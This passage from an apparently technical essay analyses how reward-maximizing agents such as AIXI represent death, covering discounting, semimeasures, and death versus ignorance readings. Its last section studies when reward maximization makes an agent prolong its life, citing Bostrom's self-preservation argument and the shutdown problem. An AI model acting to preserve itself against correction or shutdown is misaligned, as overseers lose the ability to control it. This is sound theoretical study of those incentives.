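
An immortal agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would maximize the same sum. The mortal agent's expected remaining life, counting the present step, is

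$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99} = 100 \text{ steps}.$$

*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) mentions a constant risk of death as a philosophical justification for geometric discounting, which multiplies a reward by the same factor for every step of delay. It also cites an argument by Shane Legg and Hutter that an agent needs no explicit discounting, because the environment can already represent the risks of waiting. Equation (1) follows the second approach by including the chance of death in μ. Adding a discount factor of 0.99 for the same risk would count it twice. The combined factor would be about 0.98, as if the agent expected to live for only 50 steps.

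Hutter objects that geometric discounting introduces an arbitrary time scale of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, where γ (gamma) is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, half of the total weight falls on the next 69 steps and 99% on the next 459. Whatever the time scale, some task requires planning further ahead. Hutter notes that looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. The objection has less force when γ is a survival probability, because the time scale is then a fact about the agent's circumstances, which the agent can estimate correctly or incorrectly.

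### An unknown death rate

An agent may know that its risk of death is constant without knowing how large it is. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, worked out what this implies for the value of delayed rewards. The hazard rate λ (lambda) is the risk of death per unit of time, and an agent with a known hazard rate survives for a time $t$ with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$. Suppose the agent's prior over λ is exponential with mean $k$, which makes low rates more likely than high ones. Its overall chance of survival is then the average over all possible rates:

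$$S(t) = \int_0^\infty \frac{1}{k}\,e^{-\lambda/k}\; e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \frac{1}{1 + kt}.$$

This survival curve is a hyperbola, which falls much more slowly than an exponential with the same average rate. With $k$ = 0.01, the chance of surviving for 1,000 steps is 1/11, or about 9%. If the rate were known to be 0.01, the chance would be about 1 in 22,000. Most of the chance of a long life comes from the possibility that the true rate is very low.

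Sozou wanted to explain why people in experiments discount delayed rewards in roughly this way. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) applies the result to reinforcement learning. Each prior over the hazard rate leads to its own discount function, and ordinary geometric discounting corresponds to being certain of the rate.

Hyperbolic discounting is often said to make people's preferences reverse over time. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later would rather have $100 at once than $110 the next day. With $k$ = 0.2 per day, the survival curve gives the first preference, because the $100 is worth 100/7, or about 14.3, and the $110 is worth 110/7.2, or about 15.3. If the person restarts the same curve on day 30, the preference reverses, because the $110 is then worth only 110/1.2, or about 91.7, which is less than the immediate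 $100.

But surviving for 30 days is evidence that the hazard rate is low. According to the update rule in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022), an agent that starts with this prior and survives to time $t$ still has an exponential distribution over λ, but with mean $k/(1 + kt)$. On day 30 the mean has fallen from 0.2 to about 0.029. The $110 is now worth about 107, so the agent keeps to its plan. The same holds for any two dates $t_1$ and $t_2$, because the updated chance of reaching each of them is

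$$P(\text{alive at } t_i \mid \text{alive at } t) = \frac{S(t_i)}{S(t)}.$$

The agent divides both weights by $S(t)$, which leaves their ratio unchanged.

The agent's attitude to a one-day delay changes with age. On day 0 it prefers $100 immediately to $110 the next day, but by day 30 it would rather wait. This isn't inconsistent, since the agent could have predicted on day 0 that surviving would make it more patient.

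A more serious consequence is that uncertainty about the rate can make the expected value in equation (1) infinite. The area under the curve $1/(1+kt)$ is infinite, so the agent's expected lifetime is infinite too, even though it is certain to die eventually. A known rate λ gives an expected lifetime of 1/λ, and rates near zero are likely enough under this prior to make the average of 1/λ infinite. A reward of 1 per step therefore has infinite expected value, even though its sum is finite in each possible life. Schmidhuber's older formula stops at the expected lifetime, so in this case it would have no stopping point.

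### A prize that grows while the agent waits

Suppose an agent can claim a prize once in its life. The prize starts at 0 and grows by 1 with each step the agent waits. If the agent knows its lifetime, it should wait until the last step. If instead it survives each step with probability 0.99, then after $n$ steps it must compare a prize of $n$ now with a 99% chance of $n + 1$. Waiting is better until $n = 99$, when the two options are equal, so the agent should claim after 99 or 100 steps.

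An agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead can put off collecting a reward forever. Suppose it counts only the rewards from the present step and the next one. It can have $n$ now or $n + 1$ at the next step, so it decides to wait. At the next step it faces the same choice with a larger prize and waits again. It never collects anything, although at every step it intends to claim the prize one step later.

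Looking further ahead doesn't help if the horizon keeps moving. An agent that always plans 1,000 steps ahead will keep intending to claim the prize at the end of those 1,000 steps. Hutter also warns against letting the horizon grow with age, for example by having the agent plan as far as step $k^2$ when it is at step $k$. At step 10 it would intend to claim the prize at step 100, but by step 100 it would be planning for step 10,000. If the horizon is fixed at step 1,000, the agent's remaining time runs out and it has to claim the prize.

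Lattimore and Hutter illustrate such behaviour with a prize that stays below 1. They note that programs for games such as chess still often search to a fixed depth. This seems to cause serious trouble only rarely, presumably because few games reward endless postponement.

An agent that knows it is inconsistent could treat its later selves as other players and work out what they will do. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, claiming gives a reward of 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, and so on towards 1, and each self counts only two steps. There are two stable arrangements: either the selves at odd steps would claim and those at even steps would wait, which gives the agent 1/2, or the roles are reversed, which gives it 2/3. A self whose turn it is to claim has no reason to wait, because its successor would also wait and the reward would come after the two steps it counts. Lattimore and Hutter prove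 that at least one such arrangement exists under fairly general conditions, but the theory doesn't determine which one the selves will settle on. They regard this as another reason to avoid inconsistent weights.

The uncertain hazard rate from the last example causes trouble even though the agent is consistent. After $n$ steps of waiting, the prize has an expected value of

$$\frac{n}{1 + kn}.$$

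This keeps rising with $n$ towards a limit of $1/k$, or 100 when $k$ = 0.01. The agent learns from its survival, and by its own calculation it should wait at every step. Yet if it always waits, it will die without the prize. No finite waiting time is best, so keeping to its plans does not guarantee the agent a sensible result.

### Which weights keep an agent to its plans?

Lattimore and Hutter give an exact condition for consistency. Let $d^k_t$ be the weight that an agent at step $k$ gives to a reward at step $t$. They call the weights time-consistent if, in every environment, the agent has no reason to depart later from the policy it now considers best. This holds exactly when, for each $k$, there is a number $\alpha_k$ such that

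$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d^1_t \quad \text{for all } t \ge k.$$

The agent may rescale all its weights as it ages, but it must not change their ratios. Rescaling is harmless because it multiplies the value of every policy by the same positive number. Any change in the ratios makes the agent reverse its plan in some environment. Suppose that at step 1 the weights for steps 10 and 11 are 1 and 0.9, but by step 10 they have become 1 and 0.5. At step 10 the agent must choose between a reward of 10 at once and a reward of 15 one step later. At step 1 it plans to wait, because it values waiting at 13.5 and taking the immediate reward at 10. At step 10 it takes the 10, because waiting is now worth 7.5.

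A fixed lifetime meets the condition because every step up to $T$ keeps a weight of 1, but a moving horizon fails it because a step just beyond the horizon has a weight of 0 now and 1 later. If the weight depends only on the delay $t - k$, each weight must be a constant multiple of the one before to meet the condition. Geometric discounting is therefore the only consistent rule of this kind, as the economist Robert Strotz found in the 1950s.

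Survival probabilities always satisfy the condition if the agent updates them correctly and its actions don't affect $T$. For an agent alive at step $k$, the weight on step $t$ is

$$P(T \ge t \mid T \ge k) = \frac{P(T \ge t)}{P(T \ge k)},$$

so $\alpha_k$ is proportional to $1/P(T \ge k)$. The distribution of lifetimes can have any shape. The hyperbolic curve is inconsistent only if the agent restarts it at each step, which amounts to forgetting how long it has already lived.

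Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, uses this freedom to describe agents that look further ahead as they age. In one example, step $t$ has weight $1/(t(t+1))$. The weights from step $k$ onwards add up to $1/k$, and half of that falls on the next $k$ steps, so an agent aged 100 gives half its weight to the next 100 steps. If we read the weights as survival chances, the agent's expected remaining life, counting the present step, is always one step more than its age. Hutter finds this somewhat appealing because people seldom plan further ahead than roughly the number of years they have lived.

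Later work on universal agents also ties weights to dates, though the weights don't always fall as slowly as in Hutter's example. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results from geometric discounting to weights that fall faster than a geometric sequence, a class that excludes Hutter's example.

Small departures from the condition do limited damage. Lattimore and Hutter show that an agent's loss, measured by its initial weights, is at most about the sum of the differences between the weights it uses at successive steps. So an agent loses little from rounding errors in a discount factor or from cutting off a consistent set of weights at a great enough depth. This is why a program with a distant moving horizon can behave well if it also discounts.

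### Lives without end

If the agent is certain to live forever, a policy that earns a reward of 1 per step and a policy that earns 2 per step both have an infinite total reward, so the sum can't rank them even though the second is better at every step. If rewards alternate between 1 and −1, the running total switches between 1 and 0 and has no limit.

The usual alternative is the average reward per step as the number of steps goes to infinity. This ranks a constant reward of 2 per step above 1 per step, but it ignores anything that happens in a finite time. An agent that earns nothing for a million steps and then 1 per step forever has the same average as one that earns 1 per step from the start. The average may also fail to exist. If an agent earns 1 per step for one step, 0 for the next two, 1 per step for the next four, 0 for the next eight, and so on, the running average keeps moving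 between about 1/3 and 2/3.

Hutter proves that if the average reward over the first $m$ steps has a limit as $m$ grows, and the discounted value from step $k$ onwards divided by the total remaining weight has a limit as $k$ grows, then the two limits are equal. This holds for any bounded sequence of rewards and any weights that never increase and have a finite sum. But one limit can exist without the other. With rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, the average tends to ½, while the geometrically discounted value keeps alternating between just above ½ and just below it.

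We could also try to define an immortal agent as the limit of agents with longer and longer lives. Hutter objects in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that "immortal agents are lazy". In his example, working for $s$ consecutive days earns nothing but entitles the agent to $s^2$ days of holiday, each with a reward of 1. An agent that lives for 110 days does best to work for the first 10 and take the remaining 100 off, for a total reward of 100. Repeatedly working for two days and taking four off would earn only about 73. As the agent's lifetime grows, the best agent works for longer before its first holiday, and in the limit it works forever and earns nothing.

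Hutter was unsure how much this matters in practice. He considered choosing a very large horizon that is easy to describe, such as $2^{2^{16}}$ steps. But in the holiday example, an agent with that horizon would work for about $2^{32768}$ steps before taking a day off, far longer than any machine could last. A finite horizon helps only if it is related to the agent's actual lifetime.

### Unbounded totals

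Uncertainty about the environment makes infinite expectations harder to avoid. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) studies an agent that gives positive probability to every computable environment. He assumes that a program can calculate a positive lower bound on each environment's probability from that environment's code. The agent's utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of its inputs. It is also unbounded in a way a computer can verify, so that for any number, some finite sequence of inputs guarantees a higher utility.

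Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility is also unbounded below in the same verifiable way, expected utility is always undefined. In both cases the agent can't use expected utility to choose between policies.

The proof constructs environments whose utility rises faster than their probability falls. Let $B(n)$ be the largest number that any of the first $n$ programs prints before halting. No computable function stays above $B(n)$ for all large $n$. For each program that sets a new record, de Blanc takes an environment that runs the program and then gives the agent inputs worth at least the number it printed. The lower bound on the environment's probability is computable, and so is its reciprocal, which therefore can't stay above $B(n)$. Probability times utility is then at least 1 for infinitely many of these environments,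 so the expected utility sum can't converge. The agent's past experience doesn't prevent this, because the construction can use environments that agree with everything the agent has seen.

Limiting the reward at each step to 1 doesn't solve the problem if there is no limit on the length of life. An environment can run one of de Blanc's programs, give the agent a reward of 1 per step for the number of steps the program printed, and then end the agent's life. Each such life is finite, but the expected total reward over all of them is infinite. If the agent knows that its lifetime $T$ can't exceed a trillion steps, the expected total is finite, but it depends heavily on that cap and grows without limit as the cap rises.

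De Blanc lists several ways to avoid this problem. The agent could consider fewer environments, or its utility function could be uncomputable or depend on something other than its inputs. He calls the assumption that utility depends only on inputs philosophically questionable, comparing it to supposing that people care only about their perceptions of their families. Equation (1) makes this assumption, because rewards are part of the input. He suggests that the simplest remedy is a bounded utility function. If the other assumptions stay in place, there is little alternative for computable utility functions. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) had already shown, in a similar setting, that their expected utilities converge if and only if the functions are bounded. Discounted utility is bounded if the weights have a finite sum and the rewards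 are bounded.

### Bounded totals without a best policy

A bounded utility function ensures that each policy has a finite expected utility, but there may still be no policy with the highest one. Wyeth and Hutter give an example with two actions and no discounting. The agent receives a single reward, on the first step $t$ at which it takes action 1, and the reward is

$$1 - \frac{1}{t}.$$

The reward for acting is 0.5 at step 2, 0.9 at step 10, and 0.99 at step 100. Whatever step the agent chooses, acting one step later would give a higher reward, but never acting gives 0. So there is no optimal policy, even though the agent knows exactly how its environment works and no reward exceeds 1. The procrastination paradox, which concerns agents that leave a task to their successors, has the same structure.

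Wyeth and Hutter attribute the problem to a lack of continuity. They call a utility function continuous if a long enough beginning of a history determines the history's utility as closely as we like. The utility function in the example is not continuous, because an agent that has waited for a million steps may still end up with almost 1 or with 0. They show that an optimal policy exists if utility is continuous. Lattimore and Hutter had similarly required, for undiscounted rewards, that the expected value of everything after step $t$ goes to zero as $t$ grows, whatever the agent does.

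A constant risk of death is enough to meet that requirement here. If the agent survives each step with probability 0.99, the expected reward from acting at step $t$ is proportional to $0.99^t(1 - 1/t)$, which is highest at steps 10 and 11. An immortal agent can instead settle for a policy that is nearly as good as any other. To come within 0.01 of the highest possible reward, it can act at step 100 or any later step.

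## How does the mathematics represent an agent's death?

An agent that survives each step with probability 0.99 might not receive another input, so the probabilities of its possible next inputs add up to only 0.99. We can leave the remaining 0.01 unassigned, or add an input that represents being dead and give it that probability. If the environment is known and death has a reward of 0, the two methods lead to the same choices. AIXI is a harder case because some of the unassigned probability in its beliefs has nothing to do with death.

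### Why AIXI's probabilities fall short of 1

A semimeasure assigns probabilities to the inputs that may come next, on the condition that they add up to at most 1. If $h$ is the history, $a$ the agent's action and $x$ the next input, a semimeasure ν satisfies

$$\sum_x \nu(x \mid h, a) \le 1.$$

An ordinary probability distribution, or measure, satisfies this with equality. The shortfall is the semimeasure loss:

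$$L_\nu(h, a) = 1 - \sum_x \nu(x \mid h, a).$$

If the only two possible inputs have probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, the loss is the remaining 0.1. This loss can vary with the history and the action, so a semimeasure can represent some actions as more dangerous than others.

AIXI takes its semimeasures from Solomonoff induction, a method of predicting sequences with a weighted mixture of computer programs. According to Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), the method uses semimeasures because an algorithm that approximates the mixture needs a list of its members, and no algorithm can list exactly those programs that never stop producing output.

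The argument is easiest to follow for functions of whole numbers. Suppose an algorithm could list all the computable functions $f_1, f_2, \ldots$ that return an answer for every number. Then $g(n) = f_n(n) + 1$ would also be computable and always return an answer, so it should be on the list. But it differs from each $f_n$ at $n$, so it can't be. There is no contradiction if the list also includes programs that sometimes run forever without answering. If $g$ is the 50th program on that list, computing $g(50)$ requires first computing $g(50)$, so the program never returns an answer for 50.

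A program that tosses a coin shows how this leads to missing probability. After heads, the program prints 1s forever. After tails, it prints a single 1 and then searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and it prints more 1s only if it finds one. The output always begins with 1. The probability that it begins with 11 is ½ if Goldbach's conjecture is true, because the search then never succeeds, and 1 if the conjecture is false. An algorithm can approximate this probability from below, which means that it never has to lower its estimate. It starts at ½ and raises the estimate to 1 if the search succeeds. If the conjecture is true, half of the probability goes missing after the first 1, because the program prints nothing more after tails.

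We could define a mixture that leaves out every program whose output stops. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, report that for some universal machines no algorithm can produce estimates that converge to this mixture's values, even if it can revise them both up and down. So if we want beliefs that an algorithm can approximate, we have to accept semimeasures. Sterkenburg remarks that without this requirement we could mix all computable measures, and no probability would be missing.

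### Missing inputs and death states

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the loss $L_\mu(h, a)$ as the agent's chance of dying. A policy chooses each action from a history that ends with an input, so if no input arrives, it cannot choose another action and the interaction stops. They therefore define death at step $t$ as the environment's failure to produce an input at that step. For every sequence of death probabilities, there is a semimeasure with exactly those losses.

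The second definition treats death as a state that the agent can't leave. There, the agent receives the same input forever, whatever it does, and that input includes a fixed reward $r^d$. What the agent observes in this state makes no difference, but $r^d$ determines how good or bad it is to die. An environment with a death state may also have missing probability, so at first sight an agent could die in two ways.

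Martin and colleagues connect the definitions by converting any environment μ into an environment μ′ with one additional input, the death input, whose reward is 0. While the agent is alive, the other inputs keep their probabilities from μ, and the death input gets the missing probability. Once the death input appears, it has probability 1 at every later step. The probabilities in μ′ always add up to 1, so μ′ is a measure.

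They prove that every policy has the same value in μ and in μ′, given any history in which the agent is still alive. The proof divides the expected reward at each future step into two parts. If $\gamma_k$ is the weight of a reward at step $k$, the value in μ′ is, apart from a scaling factor,

$$\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma_k\, P(\text{alive at } k)\, E[r_k \mid \text{alive at } k] \;+\; \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma_k\, P(\text{dead at } k)\, r^d.$$

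The first sum is the value in μ, because μ and μ′ agree on everything that happens while the agent lives. The second sum is zero because $r^d = 0$.

Suppose an agent has at most two steps left. It receives a reward of 1 at the first step, survives to the second with probability ½, and receives another 1 if it does. Its value is 1 + ½ = 1.5 under either definition. With a death reward of −4, the second sum would add ½ × (−4) = −2, making the value −0.5.

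An agent that uses a semimeasure therefore behaves as if death had a reward of 0, though the model doesn't include this number. This is also true of equation (1), where ending the sum at $T$ has the same effect as adding zeros forever. Whether dying is better or worse than living then depends on the signs of the other rewards.

Martin and colleagues take the agreement between their definitions as a sign that both capture something fundamental about death. That seems too strong, because μ′ gets its death probabilities from the loss in μ by construction. The theorem shows that an agent makes the same choices whichever way we write down a given risk, but it gives no independent reason to think that the missing probability in AIXI's beliefs measures a risk of dying.

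### Rewards received before the end

The theorem also depends on counting the rewards that the agent receives before it dies. AIXI's formula, in the form given earlier, doesn't do this. It multiplies the whole sum of rewards by the probability of a history that lasts until $T$. For a fixed policy, with the conditions left out, this is

$$\sum_{x_t \ldots x_T} (r_t + \cdots + r_T)\; \nu(x_t \ldots x_T).$$

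If ν is a measure, every history lasts until $T$, so every history counts. If ν is a semimeasure, some histories can end sooner, and these contribute nothing, even if the agent had already collected a large reward.

Leike and Hutter give an example in which this leads to a bad choice. One action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. The other gives a tiny reward, say 0.01, and the environment continues forever with no further reward. The value function defined by the formula above "conditions on surviving forever", as they put it. It gives the first action a value of 0, because no history that begins with that action lasts until $T$ if $T$ is 2 or more. The agent therefore chooses the second action.

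They recommend a recursive value function, which multiplies each reward by the probability of a history that lasts long enough to include it:

$$\sum_{k=t}^{T}\; \sum_{x_t \ldots x_k} r_k\; \nu(x_t \ldots x_k).$$

In the example, the first action is now worth 1 and the agent chooses it. Martin and colleagues use this version, with discounting. It agrees with equation (1), which weights each reward by the agent's chance of being alive to receive it. Leike and Hutter take no position on whether environments can really end. They recommend the change mainly because it makes the agent easier to approximate.

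### Finite lives need their own utilities

Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to utility functions that need not be sums of rewards. To take an expectation, they need probabilities for complete histories, and with a semimeasure a complete history may be finite. Let ν($h$) be the probability that the history begins with $h$ under a given policy. The probability that it consists of $h$ and nothing more is

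$$P(h) = \nu(h) - \sum_{h'} \nu(h'),$$

where $h'$ runs over all the ways to extend $h$ by one step. For the agent with a survival probability of 0.99, the probability of a life of exactly 100 steps is $0.99^{100} \times 0.01$, or about 0.0037.

The probabilities of all finite histories and the probability that the history goes on forever add up to 1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that exactly one probability measure over finite and infinite histories fits ν in this way. The missing probability is now assigned to particular finite lives, so ordinary expected utility applies again, provided the utility function also assigns a number to each finite life.

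For discounted rewards, an obvious choice is the total received up to the end. A death state with reward $r^d$ corresponds to another choice. A life of $n$ steps then has the utility

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \gamma_k r_k \;+\; r^d \sum_{k > n} \gamma_k.$$

A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty of 5 for dying at any age. This utility function isn't continuous in the sense discussed earlier, because however long the agent has survived, it could still die later and lose 5. Wyeth and Hutter's guarantee of an optimal policy therefore doesn't cover this function. The guarantee still applies to death states in the usual discounted setting, because the total weight of the remaining steps shrinks towards zero.

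### Treating missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter also propose a different reading, in which the history never ends and the missing probability represents ignorance about how it continues. They define a simple semimeasure that we can use to compare the two readings. With probability ½ the sequence ends before the first bit, and otherwise it is an endless series of fair coin tosses. The first bit is therefore 0 with probability ¼, 1 with probability ¼, and missing with probability ½.

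If we interpret the missing half of the probability as ignorance, it belongs to one or more infinite sequences, but the semimeasure doesn't specify which. The semimeasure is then compatible with every probability measure that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does, so the probability that the first bit is 1 could be anything from ¼ to ¾. A set of distributions that represents a belief in this way is called a credal set.

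Wyeth and Hutter compute expected utility with the Choquet integral. For a utility $u$ that is never negative, it is

$$\int_0^\infty \nu(u \ge b)\; db.$$

If ν is a measure, this integral is the ordinary expectation. Suppose a bet on the sequence above pays 10 if the first bit is 1 and 2 if it is 0. The bet pays at least 2 on every infinite sequence, so ν($u \ge b$) is 1 for $b$ up to 2. For $b$ above 2 and up to 10 it is ¼, because the bet pays that much only on sequences that begin with 1. The integral is 2 + 8 × ¼ = 4.

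This is also the lowest expected payment over the credal set. The worst distribution puts the whole missing half on 0, which gives ¾ × 2 + ¼ × 10 = 4. The two calculations agree for any bounded utility and any semimeasure of this kind, a result that Wyeth and Hutter take from Gilboa and Schmeidler. The Choquet integral therefore applies the worst-case rule only to the missing probability and averages over the rest as usual.

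In *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, an informal essay on this work, Wyeth imagines an opponent called Murphy who decides where the missing probability goes. If it goes missing after a certain history, Murphy can assign it only to infinite continuations of that history. The Choquet integral therefore gives each finite history the utility of its worst infinite continuation.

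For discounted rewards, treating the missing probability as ignorance often gives the same result as treating it as a chance of death. Suppose there are finitely many possible rewards, none is negative, and one of them is 0. The worst continuation then gives a reward of 0 at every step, so its total is what the agent has received so far. Wyeth and Hutter prove that in this case the Choquet integral equals the recursive value function. Agents using the two interpretations will therefore agree on the value of every policy.

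### The perilous environment

If 0 is not a possible reward, the best action can depend on which of the two readings is used. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, the agent chooses between action 1, which safely gives a reward of 1, and action 2, which gives a reward of 2 but has a ½ chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. A reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$, so the weights (½, ¼, ⅛, …) sum to 1.

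An agent that always chooses action 1 gets 1 per step for certain, which is worth 1 in total. An agent that always chooses action 2 receives its reward at step $t$ only if the history has not ended by then, which has probability $2^{-t}$. On the death reading, this policy is worth

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t} \times 2^{-t} \times 2 = 2 \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 4^{-t} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

The agent should therefore choose action 1.

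On the ignorance reading, the missing steps also have rewards. Wyeth and Hutter note that the Choquet integral for action 2 is higher than 2/3, but they don't calculate it. The figure follows from their definitions. The only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation pays 1 at every step. An agent that always chooses action 2 is then sure of at least 1 at each step, and gets a further 1 at step $t$ with probability $2^{-t}$. This makes the policy worth

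$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t} + \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 4^{-t} = 1 + \frac{1}{3} = \frac{4}{3}.$$

Always choosing action 2 is now better than always choosing action 1.

The result depends on which rewards we list as possible. If we add 0 to the list, the worst continuation gives no reward and the value of action 2 is again 2/3, even though this environment never gives a reward of 0. A third approach, Solomonoff's normalization, rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Action 2 then gives a reward of 2 with certainty at every step, so the calculation no longer includes the risk of death.

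| Policy | Death | Ignorance, rewards 1 and 2 | Ignorance, rewards 0, 1 and 2 | Normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |

A death state with a reward of 1 would also give 4/3. In general, for discounted sums of rewards, the ignorance reading is equivalent to a death state whose reward is the lowest on the list. Adding the same constant to every reward raises the lowest one too, so it doesn't change the agent's preferences on this reading, although it can change them when the death reward is fixed at 0.

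### Which values can an algorithm approximate?

The ignorance reading has a computability advantage. Wyeth and Hutter show that if an algorithm can approximate the utility of each infinite history from below, and no utility is negative, an algorithm can also approximate the Choquet value of the best policy from below. The death reading doesn't guarantee this if finite lives can have arbitrary utilities.

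The natural estimate of expected utility does not always approximate it from below, as the program that tests Goldbach's conjecture shows. Suppose that an endless series of 1s has utility 2 and a sequence that stops after a single 1 has utility 5. Until the search finds a number, the estimate is ½ × 2 + ½ × 5 = 3.5. If the search finds one, the program goes on to print 1s forever and the estimate has to fall to 2. The Choquet integral instead gives the stopped sequence the utility of its worst continuation, which is at most 2, so finding a number can only raise the estimate or leave it unchanged.

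The same problem arises for ordinary sums of rewards if some rewards are negative. If the possible rewards are 0 and −1, stopping is better than the worst continuation, and an algorithm can't in general approximate the value under the death reading from below.

For non-negative discounted rewards, the recursive value function also has a computational advantage over AIXI's original formula. As an algorithm looks further ahead, its recursive total never falls. Under the original formula the total may fall, because the earlier rewards of a history that turns out to end no longer count. Leike and Hutter use this to show that, for any margin of error, some policy within that margin of the best recursive value is limit-computable. An algorithm's answers therefore eventually settle on the right action, although there may be no way to tell when they have. Under the original formula, no such policy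 is limit-computable for some universal machines if the margin is small enough.

### Does missing probability mean death?

If a designer chooses a semimeasure to describe a mortal agent, its missing probability is the chance of death by definition. But much of the missing probability in AIXI's mixture ξ comes from programs, such as the Goldbach program, that stop producing output for reasons unrelated to any danger, so that part does not represent a chance of death.

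Sterkenburg regards semimeasures as mainly "a formal necessity" for getting the right kind of computability. He also objects to similar readings that treat the missing probability as the chance that the universe ends. The theory of prediction is supposed to be general because we can encode any problem as a sequence of bits, so he asks why we shouldn't encode the end of the universe there too. The death state does something like this for an agent by making death one more input.

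Wyeth argues in his essay that the death interpretation fails for two reasons. First, a program is most likely to stop after a history that is simple to describe, because a short program can then identify the stopping point. The agent's destruction may be one such point, but many others have nothing to do with it. Second, AIXI could predict that its machine will be destroyed without predicting that its inputs will end. It might instead expect blank inputs and expect its actions to have no further effect. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a short note on the paper, Wyeth says he does not think the death interpretation "has been sufficiently justified".

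He also doubts the alternative. Even if the missing probability represents ignorance, he sees no obvious philosophical reason for an agent to assume the worst. The essay describes normalization as natural but naive. Its advantage is that the normalized mixture can learn to predict selected bits of a sequence when an adversary chooses the other bits, while the original mixture can't. But Wyeth and Hutter see no canonical way to redistribute the missing probability, and Sterkenburg points out that normalization also gives up approximation from below. If that is acceptable, he asks, why not use a mixture of all limit-computable measures instead?

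One reader of the essay defends some pessimism on practical grounds. An agent can't deliberately achieve good results in matters it knows nothing about, so it should expect average results there, which will usually be much worse than those it can achieve on purpose. This argument justifies lowering expectations, but not assuming the worst possible result.

Wyeth suggests a more technical argument. If an algorithm can calculate how bad the worst continuation of any history would be, whatever the agent does, then a short program can behave normally up to some simple history and produce the worst continuation from there on. The universal mixture already gives such programs substantial weight because they are short. But if the best continuation is equally easy to calculate, a similar program can produce that instead. The argument would then support giving extra weight to both the best and worst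 cases, as the Hurwicz rule in decision theory does.

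## When does maximizing reward make an agent prolong its life?

Schmidhuber remarks that equation (1) allows for actions that extend the agent's expected lifespan, but an agent maximizing it may not always choose them. The formula has no term for survival. A longer life adds steps to the sum, and whether this raises utility depends on the rewards at those steps and on any rewards the agent gives up to reach them.

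### A robot that needs gasoline and a machine that builds hardware

Schmidhuber's robot that searches for gasoline needs at least a litre an hour, which it has to find in hidden depots with limited supplies. It dies when its tank runs dry or when it falls off a cliff, and after 100 years at the latest. Schmidhuber describes a maximal expected lifetime as a by-product of maximizing expected reward. This holds because he makes the robot's reward proportional to its lifetime. If every step gives the same reward $k$, then at step $t$

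$$u = k\, E[\,T - t + 1\,],$$

where $T - t + 1$ is the number of steps left, counting the present one. For positive $k$, the policy with the highest expected reward is also the one with the longest expected life. For negative $k$ it is the one with the shortest, and for $k = 0$ the robot has no reason to look for gasoline.

If rewards vary, an agent may earn more total reward by living a shorter life. Suppose the robot can stay near a depot and earn 0.1 an hour for 1,000 hours, or cross a desert and earn 1 an hour for 200 hours. If it stays, it lives five times as long but earns half as much. Another of Schmidhuber's machines has to prove or disprove Goldbach's conjecture and gets a single reward of $1/t$, where $t$ is the time it takes to produce and verify the first such proof. It needs to survive until it gets that reward, but afterwards its utility is zero whatever happens, so it has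 no reason to prolong or shorten its life.

An agent can also give up reward now for more reward later without extending its life. Schmidhuber imagines a machine with a known lifetime of 100 years that finds a proof that it should spend 10 of them building faster hardware. Suppose it earns no reward during those 10 years and then earns $g$ times its old rate. Building the hardware increases its total reward if $90g > 100$, so the hardware has to raise the rate by more than a ninth. With only 20 years left, the hardware would have to more than double the rate.

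The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that we should expect many agents to pursue self-preservation because it helps them achieve a wide range of goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that staying alive may help with one of an agent's goals while hindering another. For an agent that maximizes equation (1), any such conflict must appear in the rewards, so we can settle it by adding up the rewards.

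### A repair that costs one reward

Suppose an agent will live for three steps with a reward of 1 at each, for a total of 3. It can instead spend the first step on a repair, which means giving up that step's reward. With probability 3/4 the repair works and the agent lives for five steps. Otherwise it still lives for three. The repair is then worth

$$\tfrac{3}{4} \times 4 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 2 = 3.5,$$

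so the agent should carry it out.

If we add a constant $c$ to every reward, including the 0 at the repair step, an agent that lives for $n$ steps gets an extra $nc$. The value of any policy therefore rises by $c$ times its expected lifetime, provided this is finite. The expected lifetime is 3 steps without the repair and 4.5 steps with it, so the two values become $3 + 3c$ and $3.5 + 4.5c$.

| Constant $c$ | No repair | Repair | Better option |
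|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8 | Repair |
| 0 | 3 | 3.5 | Repair |
| −1/3 | 2 | 2 | Equal |
| −1/2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | No repair |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | No repair |

Once $c$ falls below −1/3, the agent stops repairing itself. Just below that point, an ordinary step still gives a reward of almost 2/3, but the extra steps no longer add enough reward to offset the repair.

If $T$ is fixed, the same shift does not change the choice, because both options last equally long and $c$ adds the same amount to each. The zero point of the reward scale therefore matters only if the agent can influence how long it lives. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number does not change the choice, whether or not $T$ is fixed.

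A designer could move the zero point without meaning to. In Schmidhuber's set-up, each hardware operation takes one time step, so a uniform penalty of 0.4 per operation is the same as setting $c$ to −0.4. A designer who added this penalty to discourage wasteful computation would also stop this agent from maintaining itself.

### Rewards that all have the same sign

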